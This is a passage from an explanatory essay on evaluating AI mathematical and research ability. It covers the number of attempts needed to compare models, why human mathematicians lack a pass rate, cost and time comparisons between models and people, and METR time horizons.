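Adamczewski and Bloom come closest to a fair control with FrontierMath Erdős. They built it partly because announcements of solved problems don't show when AI first became able to solve them. All five models got the same conjectures, scaffold and intended budget, with no hints or internet access, and only Astra solved any. But the models were compared at only one budget, and only Astra got further attempts, some with larger budgets.

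### How many attempts a comparison needs

Suppose the new model's true pass rate on a problem is $p_1$ and the older model's is $p_2$. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), using a test that finds a difference only 5% of the time when none exists. The number of attempts needed with each model is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

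The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. For pass rates of 50% and 25%, the formula gives about 55 attempts with each model. The last column assumes that each attempt costs $300.

| Pass rates to tell apart | Attempts with each model | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 10% | 17 | $10,200 |
| 50% and 25% | 55 | $33,000 |
| 50% and 40% | 385 | $231,000 |
| 3% and 1% | about 770 | $462,000 |

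Very large differences take few attempts to detect, but moderate ones can take more attempts than the discovery itself. With ten attempts per model, an evaluator would usually miss even a doubling of the pass rate from 25% to 50%. The formula assumes independent attempts, so more are needed if attempts tend to fail together.

When two models make one attempt at each problem on a list, only the problems that exactly one of them solves help to tell them apart. Astra solved two that Sol didn't, and Sol solved none that Astra didn't. If the models were equally good, each such problem would be as likely to favor one as the other, so a split of two to zero in either direction would occur half the time. The smallest one-sided split with a chance below 5% is six to zero.

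Astra's repeated attempts at the two problems are more informative. After its successes in the benchmark run, it solved problem 74 in all five further attempts and problem 126 in all three. Sol failed its single attempt at each. If the two models had equal pass rates on each problem, the probability that the one failure in these six attempts at problem 74 was Sol's would be 1/6. For the four attempts at problem 126, it would be 1/4. The probability of both would be 1/24, or about 4%.

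If all four other models were equal to Astra, the probability would be much smaller, about one in 4,400, because each of them failed both problems. Astra is very likely better on these two conjectures than at least some of the others, though its retries used varying budgets and scaffolds. The evidence that it is better than Sol in particular is weaker. Five more attempts by Sol at each problem would cost at most $3,000. If all ten failed, the probability of one in 24 would fall to about one in 39,000.

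## Comparing AI attempts with human mathematicians

An evaluator can run a model 50 times on one problem, each time from a fresh start, but a mathematician remembers the first attempt during the second. A developer that wants to compare its model with people therefore needs a substitute for a human pass rate, and the result of the comparison depends heavily on which substitute it chooses.

### Why people have no pass rate

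Mathematicians publish their proofs but rarely describe the months they spent on ideas that failed. Aaronson (2026) mentions an exception in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. He and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about quantum computing in 2009, and ten years later he blogged about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong. AI has since proved the conjecture.

It is also hard to say where a human attempt begins and ends. Henry Yuen's weak 2016 theorem about repeated quantum games came from a couple of years' work in graduate school. He writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that he always meant to return to the strong form, but OpenAI's model proved it first, with an argument that starts where his paper left off. His earlier work could count as a failed attempt at the strong theorem, a successful attempt at the weak one, or the first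 half of the model's proof.

Human attempts are not independent either, because people read the same papers and pick up the same beliefs about what is true. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, who contributed to the remarks by Alon and colleagues, had thought a little about the unit distance problem, but it never occurred to him to look for a disproof. If the outcomes of any two human attempts had a correlation of 0.5, 100 attempts would provide about as much information as two independent ones.

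### A human score of zero

A problem is open because everyone who tried it has failed, so the human score on any list of open problems is zero by definition.

Suppose mathematicians pose 1,000 problems and make 20 serious attempts at each, and every attempt has a 5% chance of success. The chance that all 20 attempts at a problem fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 35.8%, so about 358 problems stay open. If someone then compiles a list of those 358, all 7,160 past human attempts at the listed problems will have failed, yet a new human attempt at any of them still has a 5% chance of success.

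Now a model with a 2% pass rate attempts each problem on the list once and solves about seven. AI appears to be ahead, seven solutions to none, even though a human attempt is two and a half times as likely to succeed.

Real problems vary in difficulty, and the harder ones are more likely to stay open. If p is the chance that a human attempt at a problem succeeds, and people make n independent attempts at every problem, a new attempt at one of the survivors succeeds with average probability

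$$\frac{E[p(1-p)^n]}{E[(1-p)^n]},$$

where E is the average over all the problems posed. Suppose p is 10% for half of the 1,000 problems and 1% for the rest. After 20 attempts at each, about 61 of the easier problems and 409 of the harder ones remain. A new human attempt at one of these succeeds about 2.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the original 1,000. So a long history of failure is evidence that a problem is hard for people, but not that their chance is zero.

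Selection can also work against AI. Lists of open problems leave out those that AI has already solved, such as the three to five that Thomas Bloom would otherwise have included in FrontierMath Erdős. In the example with 358 problems, removing the seven that the model solved leaves 351 that neither side has solved. If a mathematician then solves one, people lead by one to zero.

First Proof has a different bias. Its contributors had solved every problem before submitting it, so the human score is automatically ten out of ten, which makes even ProofCouncil's nine out of ten look slightly worse than human performance. Another specialist in the same field might have solved only two of the ten in the 24 hours that First Proof gave the AI systems in June.

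### How hard people had tried

For the pilot version of FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI asked the mathematicians who contributed the problems how many people had seriously attempted each one. The answers ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. The contributors also guessed how long the mathematician best able to solve each problem would have to work on it full time to have a 50% chance of solving it. Those guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years.

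This is the closest human counterpart to OpenAI's "about half" at the top of its chart, since it pairs a success rate with a budget. But contributors stressed that their time estimates could well be no better than noise. The short estimates are also hard to reconcile with several serious failed attempts on the same problem. If a suitable person has an even chance of success in four weeks, four independent four-week attempts by such people would all fail only 6% of the time. When a problem has that history, either the people who tried were less suitable, or they gave up sooner, or the estimate is too optimistic.

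For the unit distance problem, the evidence of human attempts is testimony. Noga Alon, who heard Erdős bring up the problem in several lectures, writes that AI did "what lots of excellent human researchers tried and failed to do". Erdős also drew attention to the problem by offering $300 for a solution in 1982 and later raising the prize to $500.

Other contributors to the same remarks explain why mathematicians missed the answer despite so much effort. Bloom thinks a good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number systems could improve on Erdős's grid, and know enough class field theory to complete the disproof. He considers that combination unlikely. Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, who knew the relevant mathematics, had never heard of the problem, and Daniel Litt had seen it only on Bloom's website.

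Jacob Tsimerman's brief attempt came closest. At a colleague's suggestion, he looked for a counterexample using a changing family of number systems, but he kept their degree, a measure of complexity, bounded. The successful construction lets the degree grow. He had thought of that too, but he calls it "a very scary dynamic". Will Sawin adds that the natural first step, replacing Erdős's number system with another fixed one, gives almost exactly Erdős's bound, so someone who tried it would have seen no sign of progress.

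Alon's account is compatible with theirs. Many people worked on the problem, but apparently very few worked on an approach that could succeed.

Some other famous problems may have had less recent attention than their reputation suggests. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it is known to be hard. He was commenting on an AI proof about covering networks with loops, which combined methods that people had already tried. Litt writes that his own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, has so few researchers that arguably every problem in it is short of attention. This does not apply to every famous problem, since Yuen spent some of his hardest years on one of the problems that OpenAI's model solved in August.

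Gowers suggests measuring difficulty by the help that experts need instead of by their past failures. If hints containing k bits of information let an expert reconstruct a proof in time t, the difficulty is something like

$$2^k + t,$$

because an expert without hints could in principle try all $2^k$ possible hint sequences. "Look for a counterexample" is a one-bit hint, though worth more than that to someone who is convinced the conjecture is true. Gowers guesses that the unit distance disproof needs fairly short hints, while the 2015 proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz on a related Erdős problem would need longer ones. He says he is speculating wildly, but researchers could test the idea by giving hints one at a time to mathematicians who haven't seen the solution.

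### One comparison under three rules

Even if the human success rate were known, the result would depend on what the comparison holds equal. Suppose a mathematician works on a problem for six months, at a cost of $75,000, and has a 10% chance of solving it. Suppose also that one attempt by a model costs $300, takes ten hours and has a 0.1% chance.

The last column also includes checking the model's proofs. It assumes that every attempt ends in a plausible proof, which an expert on the same salary needs a day and a half to check, at a cost of $900. A day and a half was roughly the grading effort per solution in First Proof's June round. For equal elapsed time, the column also assumes that a single expert checks full time.

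| What the comparison holds equal | Mathematician succeeds | Model succeeds, if checking is free and instant | Model succeeds, if an expert checks each proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt each | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $75,000 each | 10% | 22% (250 attempts) | 6% (62 attempts) |
| Six months each, with one copy of the model | 10% | 35% (438 attempts) | 8% (83 attempts) |

The mathematician's success rate per attempt is 100 times the model's, but the model does better for the same money or the same time if checking proofs is free. If an expert has to read every proof, the mathematician does better on all three measures.

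Matching elapsed time also doesn't determine how many copies of the model to run. With 100 copies, the model would make 43,800 attempts in six months and almost certainly succeed. The attempts would cost $13 million, and one expert would need more than 260 years to read the results. If the system writes its proofs in Lean, the expert doesn't have to read them, but the price of an attempt should then include the cost of formalization.

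A funder choosing between a mathematician's salary and computing time should compare results at equal spending. Someone who needs an answer by a deadline should compare results over the same elapsed time, with a realistic number of copies of the AI system running. Comparing equal numbers of attempts is useful mainly for judging how much a single attempt is worth, and it favors whichever side puts more work into each attempt.

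OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is a real example of the same problem. The agents took only 88 hours, whereas Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had collaborated for about a year, using Claude and Codex, when they obtained similar results for two related systems of equations in August. The comparison is much less clear in terms of money. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites an outside estimate that OpenAI's run would have cost a customer between several million and about ten million dollars, and OpenAI itself about one million. At $150,000 a year, $1 million to $10 million pays for roughly 7 to 67 years of a mathematician's time, and nobody knows what mathematicians would have achieved with that funding.

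### Training, checking and breadth of knowledge

The $300 in the example leaves out the cost of training the model. If training cost $1 billion and the developer used the model only for 4,000 attempts at open problems, each attempt's share would be $250,000. Spread over 100 million tasks of similar size, the share would be $10. The $75,000 likewise leaves out the mathematicians' two decades of education. Someone deciding whether to run an existing model can ignore both costs, but they matter to a government choosing between training a model for mathematics and training more mathematicians.

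Checking is harder to leave out, because every attempt has to be checked. Gusev and Bernal Neira let groups of ordinary coding agents work for several weeks on optimization theory and physical science, and estimate that fully reviewing the output would take them months. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Among those who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

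A model also brings knowledge of far more fields than any one person has. When Epoch AI launched its list, it warned that an AI system might solve a problem by using an existing result that the mathematicians who had tried it didn't know. It would count such a solution as much weaker evidence of advancing ability, unless the system had adapted the result in a new way. Yuen suspects that the proof that completed his work is a similar case, using techniques that operator theorists and functional analysts probably know between them.

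Whether a solution comes from broad knowledge or deep reasoning makes no difference to a user, but it affects which humans the model should be compared with. If a problem needs two fields, a team is a fairer comparison than one specialist. Suppose five specialists working together for six months have a 50% chance of solving it. Their $375,000 would buy 1,250 unchecked attempts by the model, with a 71% chance of success, or 312 checked ones, with a 27% chance. The table also doesn't account for the difficulty of knowing which fields to recruit from before anyone has solved the problem.

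### Agents and researchers on the same questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an AI agent the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers, then asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results as conference submissions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when a model that analyzes tables is given data unlike the data it is suited to. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra credit for experiments.

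The human authors scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, and their early hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But the agents dropped those ideas after small tests, wrote papers about negative results and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues reran one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold. It spent its whole budget in just over two days and failed in much the same way.

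The human researchers had worked for months and used far more computing time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because the agents didn't use all the time and computing they had, and the reviewers mostly criticized the agents' judgment. This argument is convincing for the Opus runs but less so for Sol, which had already used most of its budget when it began testing a promising approach at scale.

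The study also had no human team working under the same limits as the agents. Researchers who started from nothing might also have produced a poor paper in six days. The questions came from papers that people had finished, so the selection guaranteed human success, as in First Proof. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had their own preferred answers. Both facts matter less when the scores are so low, but they would make a close result hard to interpret.

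These agents fell well short of a standard that people had met with more time. How they compare with people under equal limits is unknown, and two questions are too few to estimate a pass rate for AI research in general.

### Time horizons

METR compares models with people by their time horizon, as AISI does on cybersecurity tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) set the required success rate at 50%, not AISI's 80%. METR hires people to do the tasks, runs each model on them several times, and fits a curve of success against human time. One way to write such a curve is

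$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Year of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | About 110 minutes | 2025 |
| GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes | 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a work week | 2026 |

The long estimates are much less precise than the short ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR had at the time. METR added longer tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The figure for Astra comes from that update,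 as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

A two-hour horizon is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be far from 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time. A tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

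The human times also have a selection effect, because METR usually averages only the successful attempts. Suppose two people finish a task in two and eight hours and a third gives up after 20. METR's method, the geometric mean of the successful times, gives four hours. Dividing the total time by the number of successes gives 15. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that including failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

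Time horizons don't apply to open problems, because there are no successful human attempts to time. The expertise also differs. METR's contractors are skilled professionals who average about five years of relevant experience but are new to the project. Epoch AI's contributors had in mind the best mathematician for the problem, so a week of that person's work is very different from a week of a contractor's. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

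Models do worse, relative to people, when nobody can check the result automatically. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons at an 80% success rate are 33 times as long when extrapolated from METR's data as when OpenAI measured them on its own internal work. The tasks and grading differ, so the ratio doesn't measure the error in METR's figures, but it is a good reason not to assume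 that a model with a one-week horizon can replace a researcher for a week.

### What a sound human baseline needs

METR's procedure already has several features of a good baseline. METR generally gives people and models the same instructions and tools, and describes who the people are. An evaluator should also record the time people spend on failed attempts, and assign people to tasks without regard to difficulty. ErnestScribbler points out that if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, even the doubling time could be wrong, and has asked METR for the data to check.

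On research problems, the evaluator has to choose the mathematicians before anyone knows who will succeed. As in a fair comparison between two models, both sides need a stated budget and blind grading. It also matters whether the mathematicians may use AI. Many now do, so a baseline from 2026 could compare a mathematician using Claude with Claude alone.

Meeting these conditions on open problems would be slow and expensive. Twenty independent six-month attempts at one problem would cost $1.5 million at the salary used above. If two succeeded, the 95% interval for the human success rate would run from about 1% to 32%. The first success would have to stay secret until the other 19 attempts had ended.

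A more practical test would add human entrants to First Proof. Other specialists could attempt each problem for the same 24 hours as the AI systems, and referees could grade all the answers together without knowing who wrote them. Having several specialists attempt each problem would give a human pass rate that counts failures. That rate would apply to a day's work on problems that someone has already solved, which is still different from work on an 80-year-old conjecture.
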